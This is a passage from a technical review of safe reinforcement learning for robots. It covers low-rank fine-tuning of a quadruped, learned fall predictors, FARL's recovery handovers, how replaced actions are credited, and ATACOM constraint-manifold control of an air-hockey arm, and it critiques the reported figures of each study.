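A new task may need a higher rank. In *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyngset, Raanaas and colleagues (2026) took a simulated arm that had learned to pick up and place an object and fine-tuned it for six other tasks, with 100 training runs for each setting. Rank 1 was consistently enough for four tasks, including opening a drawer and using a hammer. The other two were harder and needed ranks of about 2 to 8. One of these was putting a ball through a hoop, where rank 1 often failed. Daneshmand and colleagues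 tested only on flat ground and expect that stairs or debris might also need a higher rank.

### Counting the failures

For each of three set-ups, Daneshmand and colleagues counted mechanical failures during training, such as falls and collisions, and averaged them over four runs with different random seeds:

| Average failures per run | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no trigger | 14.25 | 69 |
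| Full fine-tuning, with trigger | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL (rank 1, with trigger) | 0 | 2 |

These failures very probably happened in simulation, though the paper does not say so outright. Its comparison on the physical robot covered only the jump, and only full fine-tuning with the trigger, whereas the counts also cover trotting and full fine-tuning without the trigger. Those were tested in simulation, by moving the policy from the simulator it had learned in to another with different contact physics.

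The paper's text also disagrees with its table. For the jump with full fine-tuning and the trigger, the text gives 27 failures where the table has 17.5, and it has a leftover "x" where the table has 69. In the text, SLowRL has no failures on any seed, although an average of 2 over four jump runs means eight failures in total. A later passage gives the failure counts as "under 20", which fits neither 69 nor 27. The table is at least complete, but the jump figures need some caution.

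If the results are taken at face value, the trigger alone roughly halved the failures in trotting and removed about three quarters of them in jumping. Replacing full fine-tuning with rank-1 updates then removed most of the remaining failures. Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that the low rank filters out destabilising changes. That is plausible, but they did not test rank-1 updates without the trigger, and they do not report how often the trigger fired. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each method to maximise learning speed. A lower rate might have reduced the number of falls during full fine-tuning, but learning would have been slower.

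SLowRL's commands also became smoother. The average change from one command to the next fell by 88.9% during trot training, compared with 38.9% with full fine-tuning. For the jump, the reductions were 35.7% and 5.7%, respectively. Sudden changes in command strain motors and gears even when the robot stays upright. Each percentage is relative to that method's own starting point, so it does not show how rough the commands were at their worst.

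### Why the value network could not stay frozen

When Daneshmand and colleagues froze the value function and trained low-rank updates on the policy alone, the policy failed to learn a good gait. The value function's final error was 0.2, compared with 0.007 when it could adapt.

The reason lies in the advantage. In its simplest form, PPO estimates it as

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value function's estimate for the current state and V(s′) its estimate for the next one. Suppose that in the original simulator a hard push-off leads to a state worth 10, and a gentle one to a state worth 6. In the new physics the robot slips after a hard push-off, so that state is worth only 4. A frozen value function still rates it at 10. Training therefore makes hard push-offs likelier, and however often the robot slips, the estimate never changes. In practice PPO mixes in rewards from later steps,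 which reduces the error but does not remove it.

Errors do harm mainly in states that the new physics has made better or worse relative to others. On a robot, these are likely to include slippery landings and other states close to a fall. An error that was the same in every state would do little harm, because it would almost cancel in the subtraction.

So the policy's safety during training depends partly on a network that doesn't send commands to the motors. Freezing that network avoids the abrupt readjustment that FORCE was designed to prevent, but the policy then learns from the wrong physics.

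Adapting every layer worked better than adapting only some layers or adding a separate correction in parallel, similar to a residual policy. Daneshmand and colleagues think the parallel correction could not fix errors in how the inner layers represented the robot's state.

### One hour on the robot

In the hardware experiment, the Go2 practised the jump while a motion-capture system measured its position and speed. With SLowRL, the average reward rose from −19 to −7 in 60 minutes. Full fine-tuning with the same trigger levelled off near −15. The timing of the feet also matched the planned contact pattern 9% better after training with SLowRL.

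This shows that rank-1 updates can improve a dynamic movement on a real robot within an hour. It does not confirm the failure counts from simulation, because Daneshmand and colleagues do not report falls or handovers separately for the hardware. The often-quoted 46.5% saving in training time also comes from simulation and is the average of a 38% reduction for the trot and 55% for the jump.

### What zero failures in four runs can prove

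SLowRL's best result is the zero for trotting. Suppose each training run has the same probability p of containing at least one failure, and the runs are independent. The chance that four runs all pass without one is (1 − p)⁴. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

Four clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 50% per training run. Bringing the upper bound on that rate below 5% would take 59 clean runs in a row.

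SLowRL's zero failures in four simulated runs make it reasonable to believe that it fell less often than full fine-tuning in this test, but they give little idea of how often it would fall in absolute terms. If failures occur independently at a steady rate, four clean runs put SLowRL's average below about 0.75 per run with 95% confidence. Full fine-tuning with the trigger averaged 7.5, and luck is not a good explanation for a gap that large.

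Even the 53% applies only to more runs like these four, which all began with the same base policy on flat ground. A different floor or a worn motor could change p, and running more seeds in the same simulator would not reveal the change.

### Tilt limits and learned fall predictors

SLowRL's trigger depends on limits that a person chose. A tilt limit is easy to understand and stays the same when the policy changes, but tilt alone does not determine whether a robot will fall. A robot leaning 25 degrees on a slope may be stable, while one leaning 15 degrees may already be rotating too fast to recover.

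SafeExplorer's tests on a simulated two-legged walker show how a badly chosen limit fails. The trigger combined the walker's loss of height (in metres) and its tilt (in radians) into one distance from upright, and fired when that distance exceeded a threshold that rose during training. A walker that sank straight down could reach a distance of only about 0.55 before the attempt ended as a fall, so once the threshold rose past that, the trigger could not fire in this kind of fall. In runs with this trigger, 61% of falls came in attempts where it never fired.

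Rescaling the two measurements so that sinking and tipping both reached 1 at the point of a fall made a large difference. With a tight threshold and a good recovery controller, the trigger reduced falls from 37,954 to 9,634, but it also reduced the reward by a quarter. With weaker recovery controllers, which saved 72% or 58% of doomed states in an offline test, the same trigger led to roughly three times as many falls as no trigger, because it frequently handed over to a poor controller.

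A tilt limit also cannot detect a cable on the floor until the robot has tripped over it. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) handled known obstacles by simulating the Go2's next five footsteps and moving the planned foot positions if the simulation predicted a collision. Its hardware tests used a frozen policy, so they do not cover a policy that changes during fine-tuning.

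A fall predictor can learn from examples to separate safe states from unsafe ones. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained one on simulated attempts by a Go2. They labelled a state unsafe if the robot fell within a fixed number of further steps, and safe otherwise, with more weight on unsafe states closer to the fall. Five networks make the prediction, and the system gives priority to the more pessimistic ones. Because falls become rare as the policy improves, the training software stores old unsafe examples separately and keeps using them.

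Ju and colleagues compared their predictor with SafeFall, an earlier one designed for humanoids, while the simulated Go2 received random pushes. Their terms need care. They call it a "false positive" when the predictor labels an unsafe episode safe, which is a missed fall. Their "false negative" is a safe episode labelled unsafe, which is a false alarm. Converted into detection and false-alarm rates, per episode rather than per action, and with steps converted to seconds, the results are:

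| Predictor and ground | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and colleagues, flat | 92.0% | 7.4% | 0.60 s |
| SafeFall, flat | 83.2% | 1.6% | 0.24 s |
| Ju and colleagues, uneven | 82.4% | 6.1% | 0.50 s |
| SafeFall, uneven | 75.2% | 1.3% | 0.34 s |

The newer predictor misses fewer falls than SafeFall and warns earlier, but it raises more than four times as many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 episodes on flat ground were heading for a fall, it would catch about nine and interrupt 73 safe episodes, while SafeFall would catch about eight and interrupt 16. For a robot in training, the extra interruptions may be worth it if a fall is expensive and the recovery policy needs the extra third of a second of warning.

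These rates are less reliable than they appear. With 8% misses and 7.4% false alarms, about 92% of episodes should be classified correctly, but Ju and colleagues report an accuracy of 62%. At least one of the figures must use a different definition from the one they state. They also computed the error rates from only the last five steps of each episode, a tenth of a second. A predictor that runs throughout a ten-second episode has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

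None of these studies compared a tilt limit with a learned predictor on the same robot. Ju and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and suggest retraining the predictor on real data. Daneshmand and colleagues found that learning the safe region only in simulation often did not work, because its boundary did not match the real robot's contact physics. They want future versions to learn the region on the hardware, but a robot can learn where the boundary lies only from states close to a fall.

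## Predicting failures and handing over to a recovery policy: FARL

A walking robot's posture gives at least some sign of a coming fall, but when an arm pushes a cup towards a wall, its steady joints give no warning that the cup may break. Whether it breaks depends on the next second or so of motion. Several systems therefore learn from examples to predict failures, and hand control to a recovery policy when the predicted risk is too high.

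### The origin in Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, split the controller in two. A task policy pursues the reward and ignores safety, while a recovery policy tries only to reduce the risk of a violation. A *safety critic*, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation, determines which of the two acts. It learns to satisfy

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ]

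where c is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ_risk makes distant violations count for less. If the estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy's action runs instead.

The critic needs examples of violations, so Thananjeyan and colleagues collected some before practice began, for instance by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task of pulling a block from among others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough. Skipping this preparation hurt results much more than not training the critic and recovery policy further during practice.

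FARL was also used to train a physical surgical research robot, which had to bring its tool within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles. Over three runs, FARL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method.

In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had predicted the danger, but the recovery policy could not get the robot out of it. A better critic would help in these cases only if it predicted the danger earlier.

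### Three sets of demonstrations

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, adapted this design to policies that have already learned from demonstrations. Their system, FARL, aims to prevent failures that a person has to put right, such as a broken glass or a ball that has rolled out of reach. It uses three sets of recordings:

- *Task demonstrations* show the task completed, and train the task policy.
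- *Recovery demonstrations* show how to avoid or escape from situations close to failure, and train the recovery policy.
- *Failure demonstrations* show actions that lead to a failure. Together with the task demonstrations, they train a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action.

Li and colleagues first train each of the two policies to imitate its demonstrations, then improve it through reinforcement learning on recorded data. Once practice on the robot begins, they update only the task policy. The recovery policy and the world model stay fixed because practice yields too few failures to train the recovery policy further. They report that keeping the recovery policy fixed made exploration safer.

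### The handover rule

The world model compresses the robot's observation into a short list of numbers, z, and predicts how z will change after each action. One of its outputs, C_θ, estimates whether a given step is a violation. At every control step, the software lets the task policy continue inside the model for H more steps and adds up the predicted violations:

C_H = Σ γ_riskⁱ⁻ᵗ C_θ(zᵢ, aᵢ), for i from t to t + H

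If C_H is at or below a threshold ε_safe, the task policy's action runs on the robot. Otherwise the recovery policy acts.

Suppose H is 3, γ_risk is 0.9, and the model outputs 0, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6 for the current step and the next three. The discounted sum is then about 0.64, which would trigger a handover if the threshold were 0.5. The sum can exceed 1 because a puck that stays outside its boundary adds to it at every step. It is therefore not a probability, and engineers have to tune the threshold to the task.

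Thananjeyan and colleagues trained Recovery RL's critic on the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies, so its estimate accounts for later help from the recovery policy. FARL instead predicts what will happen if the task policy continues alone. It can therefore hand over control even when a later handover would still prevent the failure, which is more cautious but interrupts the task more often.

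The forecast always uses the newest version of the task policy, so it reflects changes in how the robot will act. But FARL does not update the model with data from practice, and the model's predictions become less reliable in situations unlike its training data.

### Failures in simulation

To test FARL, Li and colleagues built FailureBench, a set of four tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm. The arm must push a puck without letting it leave the workspace, hit a ball into a goal without letting it roll out of bounds, push a fragile object to a target behind a wall, or push an object past a fragile vase. Each task had 20 medium-quality demonstrations, 120 recovery demonstrations from a scripted controller, and 20,000 to 200,000 recorded steps of failure data. They produced the failures by running the pretrained policy with added noise, so that the data would resemble the failures exploration was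 likely to cause.

The main comparison was with Uni-O4, the fine-tuning method on which FARL builds, which has no failure prediction. FARL reduced the number of episodes with a failure by 43.6% on average and by 65.8% in the best case. Li and colleagues also replaced FARL's safety parts one at a time. The table gives the average number of failure episodes in a million steps of practice:

| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With planning instead of a recovery policy |
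|---|---|---|---|
| Puck in workspace | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Ball in bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile object and wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Object past vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

FARL still failed often. In the wall task, it failed about once every 295 steps. At five commands per second, the rate used in the later tests on a real arm, that would mean about one broken object a minute. Even in the ball task, somebody would have to fetch the ball about every four minutes.

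Recovery RL's simpler critic led to more failures than FARL's predictor in every task. The difference was largest in the ball task, at 92% more failures, but in the vase task it was smaller than the variation between runs. Li and colleagues attribute FARL's advantage to its explicit prediction of future steps. That fits the ball result, since the danger from a rolling ball depends on where it will be several steps later. However, the two predictors also differ in their networks and training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of predicting future steps.

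The planning version sampled many action sequences, discarded those the world model rated unsafe, and chose the best of the rest. It did especially badly with the ball. As with FIND's gate, the search and the safety check rely on the same model, so they share its errors. The recovery policy instead draws on demonstrations of successful manoeuvres.

The three constrained methods in the comparison were PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and P3O, which also penalises violations. All three started from the same pretrained policy as FARL and ended with low returns:

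| Task | FARL's return | Range of the three constrained methods |
|---|---|---|
| Puck in workspace | 4,594 | 95 to 421 |
| Ball in bounds | 2,277 | 405 to 693 |
| Fragile object and wall | 3,220 | −995 to 269 |
| Object past vase | 1,227 | 47 to 544 |

Li and colleagues suspect that the objectives of these methods move the policy away from the behaviour it had already learned. They report an average advantage of more than 800% for FARL, but a percentage means little when some returns are negative. They also give no failure counts for the three methods. Because a low return may come from a policy that fails constantly or from one that barely moves, the comparison shows that these methods lost task performance, but not whether they were any safer. FARL could also use the recovery and failure demonstrations.

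### Fifty episodes on a Franka arm

Li and colleagues ran three tasks on a real Franka arm. In the first, the arm pushed an object, which they treated as fragile, to a target behind a wall. In the second, it pushed an object while a person moved a decorative flower into its path. In the third, it kicked a ball across uneven artificial turf without letting it roll out of bounds. A camera tracked the objects, and the system ran at about five steps per second.

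Preparation took 30 to 60 minutes per task. An operator steered the arm to record 40 to 80 trajectories, including deliberate failures of the kinds the robot was likely to encounter on its own. The arm then practised each task for 50 episodes with FARL and another 50 with Uni-O4.

FARL had 73.1% fewer failures on average. This is a large reduction, and it was measured on hardware while the policy was learning, which is rare among tests of action gates. But the count is of failing state-action pairs, the individual control steps at which the robot was in a failure, and a single incident can last several steps. If the gate shortened ten collisions from ten steps each to three, the count would fall by 70% with no fewer collisions. FARL probably prevented many incidents, but the published figure does not show how many.

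The choice of failure demonstrations also limits the result. The operator demonstrated expected failures for the world model, and the tasks then produced mostly those failures. Demonstrating expected failures is a sensible way to prepare a robot, but it does not test whether the model would detect one that nobody had thought of, such as a gripper catching on a cable.

The reported gain in task performance, 11.3%, is FARL's average improvement over its own starting point. Calculated the same way, Uni-O4 improved by about 15%:

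| Task on the real arm | Uni-O4, before and after | FARL, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile object and wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
| Moving obstacle | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
| Ball on turf | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

FARL scored higher at the start of all three tasks and at the end of two, but scores varied widely between episodes. The results suggest that the gate did not prevent learning, but do not show that it improved learning.

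### Which action gets the credit

When a gate replaces an action, the robot carries out a different action from the one the task policy proposed. The reward and the next state result from the action carried out. The learning software has to store either the proposed action or the executed one with them.

Suppose the policy proposes a hard kick, the recovery policy taps the ball instead, and the tap earns a reward of 2. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, describes these options:

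| Method | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | hard kick | 2 |
| Adaption penalty | hard kick | 2 minus a penalty |
| Safe action | tap | 2 |
| Both | one record with the kick and one with the tap | 2 minus a penalty for the kick, 2 for the tap |

The naive record, which pairs the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one, is accurate if the gate is treated as part of the robot's surroundings, because proposing a hard kick then does result in a tap. Recovery RL stores steps this way. When Thananjeyan and colleagues stored the executed action instead, the robot rarely completed the task. They explain that the policy then never learns what its own proposal leads to and may keep making it.

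FARL's task policy improved even though FARL stores the executed action. The learning algorithms probably explain part of the difference from Recovery RL, whose task policy follows a critic that estimates the value of individual actions. If the hard kick never appears in the data, the critic has to extrapolate its value, and if the estimate is too high, the policy keeps proposing the kick. FARL uses PPO, which makes a tap more likely when it turns out better than expected. Its task policy also learns partly by imitating the recovery policy.

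This has the same problem as SLowRL's handovers, because the old policy did not choose the stored action. If commands are normally distributed around an average, an action four standard deviations away pulls that average four times as hard as an action one standard deviation away with the same advantage. Recovery actions can easily be that unusual. And if the tap has a negative advantage, perhaps because it delays the goal, training pushes the policy away from the safe action. SafeExplorer avoids both effects by leaving replaced steps out of the policy update, but its policy learns less from each handover.

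Storing the proposed action has a different drawback, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls *action aliasing*. If a filter that picks the nearest safe action, like the one Park and colleagues tested, limits the speed towards a wall to 0.1 metres per second, proposals of 0.2 and 2 metres per second produce the same motion and the same reward. The policy can't learn from this data that the first was nearly acceptable. A separate recovery policy makes the problem worse, because all blocked proposals in a given state lead to the same recovery behaviour.

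Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, show how handovers can stall learning. They trained a simulated cart to balance a pole at a target position, with a safe controller that always steered towards the centre of the track. When the target was at the centre, the learned policy and the safe controller steered towards the same point. When the target was 10 or 20 cm away, the safe controller repeatedly pulled the cart back. The number of interventions fell for about 20,000 steps and then stopped falling, while the error in the value estimates rose sharply.

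Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two actions:

a = (1 − λ) a_task + λ a_safe

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the robot approaches the edge of the safe region. Until λ reaches 1, the task policy's proposal still affects what happens, so the learning software can distinguish slightly risky proposals from very risky ones. In all three versions of the task, λ fell during training. Cao and colleagues also trained a physical cart and pole this way, at 50 commands per second, and λ fell there too. They derived their safe controller from a mathematical model of the system. Such a model is much harder to write for a ball on uneven turf.

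### What FARL's theorem assumes

Li and colleagues argue that replacing risky actions improves performance as well as safety, and they support this with a theorem:

ΔJ_FARL ≥ ΔJ_baseline + p · δ · (1 − ε_rec) − O(ε_rec)

The two ΔJ terms are the improvements in return with and without FARL. Here p is the average probability that the task policy proposes a risky action, and ε_rec is the largest allowed probability that the recovery policy's action is risky. The last term is a loss proportional to ε_rec.

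The theorem assumes that the task policy sometimes proposes risky actions and that the recovery policy nearly always chooses safe ones. Both assumptions are reasonable. The theorem also assumes that safe actions have a higher average advantage for the task than risky ones, by at least some δ > 0.

The third assumption, that safety and task performance are aligned, matters most. They are aligned in the ball task, since a ball that has rolled out of bounds cannot reach the goal. They may not be when the shortest path runs close to the vase, or when the object can hit the wall and still reach the target with full reward. On the real arm, FARL finished below Uni-O4 only in the wall task, and the difference was too small to mean much.

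The conclusion does not quite follow even if all three assumptions hold, because the third is about the average safe action, while the robot carries out the particular action that the recovery policy chooses. Suppose risky actions have an average advantage of 0 and safe ones 0.2, but the recovery policy always backs away, which is safe but has an advantage of −0.3. All three assumptions hold, with δ = 0.2 and ε_rec = 0, but each replacement makes the task result worse, so the theorem must also assume that the recovery actions themselves are good for the task.

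The term ΔJ_baseline is zero by definition, because in the proof it is the average advantage of the task policy's own actions, and advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. The theorem therefore compares the actions carried out with the gate to those the policy would have taken without it. What PPO learns from the replaced steps depends on the crediting problems above, and the theorem does not describe it.

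### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) proves a result that does not require safe actions to be better for the task. The result concerns a *perfect safety filter*, which replaces every action that could take the robot out of the set of states from which it can stay safe forever, and leaves all other actions alone.

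Their theorem shows that the best policy that can be learned with this filter on earns the same return as the best policy that never violates safety. A policy that is already safe passes through the filter unchanged, so the filter does not lower its return. Any policy that runs through the filter behaves safely, so it can't do better than the best safe policy. The policy can therefore be trained for return alone, as long as the filter stays in place.

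The theorem shows only that the filter doesn't reduce performance below that of the best *safe* policy. If the fastest way to the goal involves brushing the vase, the filter blocks it, and the robot will be slower than an unconstrained one.

It also requires that practice start in a safe state and that the filter and the robot's surroundings stay the same over time. FARL does not meet these conditions. Its gate misses failures and blocks some actions that a later handover could have made safe. Its forecast depends on the current task policy, so the gate may block an action and then, after a policy update, allow the same action in the same state. Recovery RL has a similar problem because its critic keeps learning. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory for such changing conditions is unfinished.

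The result concerns the long run, so it doesn't bound how much practice the robot needs. Action aliasing can greatly slow learning without changing which policy is best. A method that takes ten million steps to reach the best safe policy may be useless on a physical robot.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car, in two driving tasks with five training runs each. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a safe stop. There were no violations with this filter. The other used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than the two unfiltered comparison methods. With both filters, the car's final return matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

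The clean record depended on an accurate simulator and on a stationary car being safe. Many robot tasks have no safe resting state. An arm that freezes while pouring water keeps spilling, and a humanoid that freezes mid-step falls over.

### Taking the filter away, or adding it later

The theorem applies to a policy and its filter together. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured what happens when they come apart. In simulation, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The filter changed each proposed velocity as little as necessary to avoid a collision. Some versions also had a penalty in the reward that grew with the size of the filter's correction. The success rates over 1,000 random layouts were:

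| Trained with | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without one. Heading straight for an obstacle had never caused a collision during training, so training did little to discourage it.

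The penalty deals with both this and action aliasing. With the settings of the navigation task, a correction of 0.05 in the agent's velocity lowers the score by about 6 points, and one of 0.5 lowers it by about 113, so the milder of two proposals scores better even when the filter turns both into the same motion. When the agent had to run without a filter, training with the penalty alone worked almost as well as training with both the penalty and the filter. The filter made training safer, which is the more important benefit if training happens on a real machine. Yang and colleagues trained in simulation and then ran the resulting policy on a humanoid.

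Li and colleagues do not report how FARL's fine-tuned policies behave with the gate switched off. Because a recovery policy kept stepping in during fine-tuning, a good success rate with the gate on is only weak evidence that the policy would do well alone.

Adding a filter after training has the opposite problem. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the theorem to two-player games and trained simulated four-legged robots to race past each other to the opposite end of a small field. For the matches, they added a filter to four kinds of policy that had trained without one. The share of matches without a violation rose by up to 22 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7.4 points. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, three of the four won less often with the filter, and the largest drop was from 68% to 46%. These policies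 kept proposing actions that the filter then overrode. A policy that had trained with the same filter won about 77% of its matches in both games.

Wu and colleagues then ran the attack-and-defence game on a real Unitree Go2 against a person, without further learning. The policy trained inside the learned filter still committed a violation in 3 of 20 trials.

### Corrections that lead into unfamiliar situations

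In *Intervention-Robust VLA* (November 2026), Huang, Chang and colleagues found that pretrained policies are especially vulnerable to a filter added late. They trained two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, to put a sponge in a basket and to close a drawer with a real Franka arm. Each had 200 demonstrations per task, in which the arm could take the direct path. In the tests, an obstacle blocked that path, and the policies were no longer learning.

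Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every trial, even though it completed the task in 30% to 70% of them. With a filter that steered it around the obstacle, the arm never collided, but π0.5 completed only 5% of its trials in each task, and GR00T N1.5 completed 40%. The corrections had moved the arm into positions that none of the demonstrations covered, where the policies produced unreliable actions.

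This does not contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which concerns policies that have learned with the filter in place until they can improve no further. A pretrained policy at the start of gated practice is much like these VLAs. It can learn from the unfamiliar situations the gate puts it in, but its success rate may drop first, and the extra failed attempts wear the hardware. FARL's recovery demonstrations help only partly, because they train the recovery policy to get the robot out of risky situations, but the task policy has to continue from wherever the recovery ends.

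Huang and colleagues found that more varied demonstrations helped a lot. They kept 50 of the direct demonstrations and replaced the other 150 with curved or sideways paths to the same goal, recorded without obstacles. With the filter on, the robot completed 65% to 75% of trials without a collision. Demonstrations of several ways around an obstacle raised this to between 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the gap between 5% and at least 65% is too large to be chance.

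The filter was still necessary after training on the varied demonstrations. Huang and colleagues tested π0.5 without it in the sponge task. With obstacles like those used in data collection, the policy trained on curved and sideways paths avoided collisions in 80% of trials, and the policy trained to go around obstacles avoided them in 65%. With unfamiliar obstacles, the rates fell to 50% and 35%.

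## Limits computed from geometry and physics: the air hockey robot

FARL could predict only failures that resembled its recorded ones, but many hazards can be predicted without recordings. Engineers know where a table stands, how long an arm's links are and how fast its joints can turn, so software can calculate whether a motion would cause a collision. Roboticists call an action gate a *shield* when its rule comes from a model of the robot and its surroundings or from a written specification of what is unsafe.

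### Limits in the motor controller

The simplest limits operate below the policy, in the software that drives the motors. This software limits each joint's angle and speed and each motor's torque (turning force). It also sets the arm's compliance, which is how far the arm gives way when pushed. If a measured force or speed still crosses a threshold, a protective stop halts the arm.

These limits hold whatever the policy has learned and need no camera, but they do not account for the robot's surroundings. A joint angle that is harmless in an empty room may bring the gripper into someone's face. Force limits also act only after contact. When the comparison method IBRL pushed a peg too hard against its board, the arm faulted, which ended the push but could not prevent it. A torque cap also does not remove the energy of an arm that is already moving. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kg carries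 about 0.6 joules at 0.5 metres per second and 2.5 joules at 1 metre per second.

The current international standard for industrial arms is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), usually known as ISO 10218-1. It sets requirements for inherently safe design, risk-reduction measures and the information supplied with the robot. In the European edition, ISO links separate clauses to normal, operational and emergency stops, and many more to the safety and reliability of the control system. Reliability matters because a speed limit offers no protection if it fails along with the program it is meant to restrain. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, very weak robots usually need only performance level b, a low grade of reliability for safety functions, while nearly all others face stricter requirements. A research shield running on an ordinary computer has no such grade unless somebody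 assesses it, so it should supplement the rated limits rather than replace them.

The standard covers less than its title suggests, because ISO treats the robot as an "incomplete machine" and excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots to which the public has access. A second part covers the gripper, the workpiece and the space around the arm. The Robot Report explains that this part deals with integration and emphasises risk assessment. The same arm is more dangerous when it holds a knife, and a moving base also changes the hazard. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* notes that manufacturers now have to explain how the robot's speed limit applies when the base moves. If the limit holds the hand to 25 cm/s relative to the base, and the base rolls forward at 50 cm/s, the hand can hit something at 75 cm/s.

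### Turning limits into directions of motion

Air hockey is a demanding test for limits that take the surroundings into account, because the arm has to swing a mallet quickly across a table without hitting the table or its edges. *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Tateo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for such tasks, ATACOM ("acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold").

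Engineers first write every limit as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the robot. If the mallet has to stay to the left of a rail at 50 cm, then k = x − 50. ATACOM adds a *slack variable* μ, which is never negative, to turn the inequality into an equation:

k(s) + μ = 0

The slack is the room left before the limit, which is 10 cm when the mallet is at 40 cm. All combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equations form a surface, or manifold, and the robot stays within its limits as long as it moves along that surface.

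To remain on the surface, k and μ have to change at equal and opposite rates. A mallet that moves 1 cm towards the rail uses up 1 cm of slack. ATACOM makes the slack harder to use up as it shrinks:

dμ/dt = α(μ) u_μ

Here u_μ is a bounded virtual command, and α falls to zero as μ falls to zero. The slack can therefore keep shrinking but never reach zero.

At each step, the software finds the directions in which the robot and the slack can change together without breaking the equations. These are the tangent directions, and the policy's action determines how far to move along each. A command parallel to the rail passes unchanged. For a command u straight towards the rail, the resulting speed is

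v = u · α / √(1 + α²)

Suppose α = 10μ, with μ in metres, and the policy commands a speed of 1 m/s toward the rail. The mallet moves at 71 cm/s when it is 10 cm from the rail, 10 cm/s at 1 cm, and 1 cm/s at 1 mm. In this example, motion away from the rail slows by the same factor, so a gentle α can slow the robot too much. In a two-dimensional simulation, the gentlest setting kept the robot from reaching its target in time. A steeper α distorts the policy's commands less, but the controller must run more often.

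The complete command has three parts:

a_safe = a_drift + a_err + B a

B contains the tangent directions, and a is the policy's action. The first term compensates for changes that the policy did not cause, such as an obstacle moving closer. The second term pulls the robot back if it has already broken a limit.

No recovery policy takes over, so the learning software can store the policy's own action with its outcome and avoid FARL's crediting problem. Action aliasing does not occur either, because a larger action towards the rail still produces faster motion than a smaller one.

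### A day of practice on the real arm

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) used ATACOM to fine-tune a policy on a physical KUKA arm. The policy chose speeds for the arm's seven joints 50 times a second. The setup had 21 limits: 14 for the joint angles, five that kept the mallet at the right height and inside the table, and two that kept other parts of the arm off the table.

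The policy had learned in simulation, where it scored in 87% of attempts, but on the real arm it scored in 12%. The mallet still hit the puck hard, but small differences from the simulation in how the arm and the puck moved sent the shots wide. The arm then practised for 3,000 attempts over about 24 hours, while a second robot returned the puck to the table, and its success rate rose to 71%. A conventional planning program scored in 30% of attempts, though with faster shots.

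The policy got worse before it improved. After 500 attempts it scored less often than at the start, even though the team had first collected 100 attempts with the policy unchanged and used them to correct the value function. FORCE was designed to prevent this same problem. A shield is most useful during this period, because the policy is changing quickly and getting worse.

Liu and colleagues ran a 100-attempt test of the policy every 500 attempts, and report that the largest violation in these tests was close to zero. They don't give a figure for the 3,000 practice attempts, when the same limits applied but the policy was exploring. In simulation, with an accurate model of the arm, 0.1% of training attempts contained a violation. At that rate, about three of the 3,000 practice attempts would contain violations, possibly all tiny.

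Liu and colleagues attribute the violations in simulation mainly to the control rate and to the arm not following its commands exactly. The mathematics assumes continuous control, but a mallet moving at 1 m/s travels 2 cm between decisions. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications*, a plain-language account of the method, says this is why violations cannot be exactly zero.

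Errors in the model of the arm also affect safety. In further simulations, Liu and colleagues gave ATACOM a wrong figure for the arm's top speed. When the figure was too high, ATACOM issued commands the motors could not carry out, the controller cut them down to the real limit, and violations increased. When the figure was too low, violations generally decreased, but shots were slower and fewer scored. A low estimate is therefore safer when engineers are unsure how fast a worn motor can still run.

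### Keeping the limits while the policy changes

Unlike the forecasts of FARL's gate, the ATACOM calculation does not depend on the policy's weights, so an update cannot alter it.

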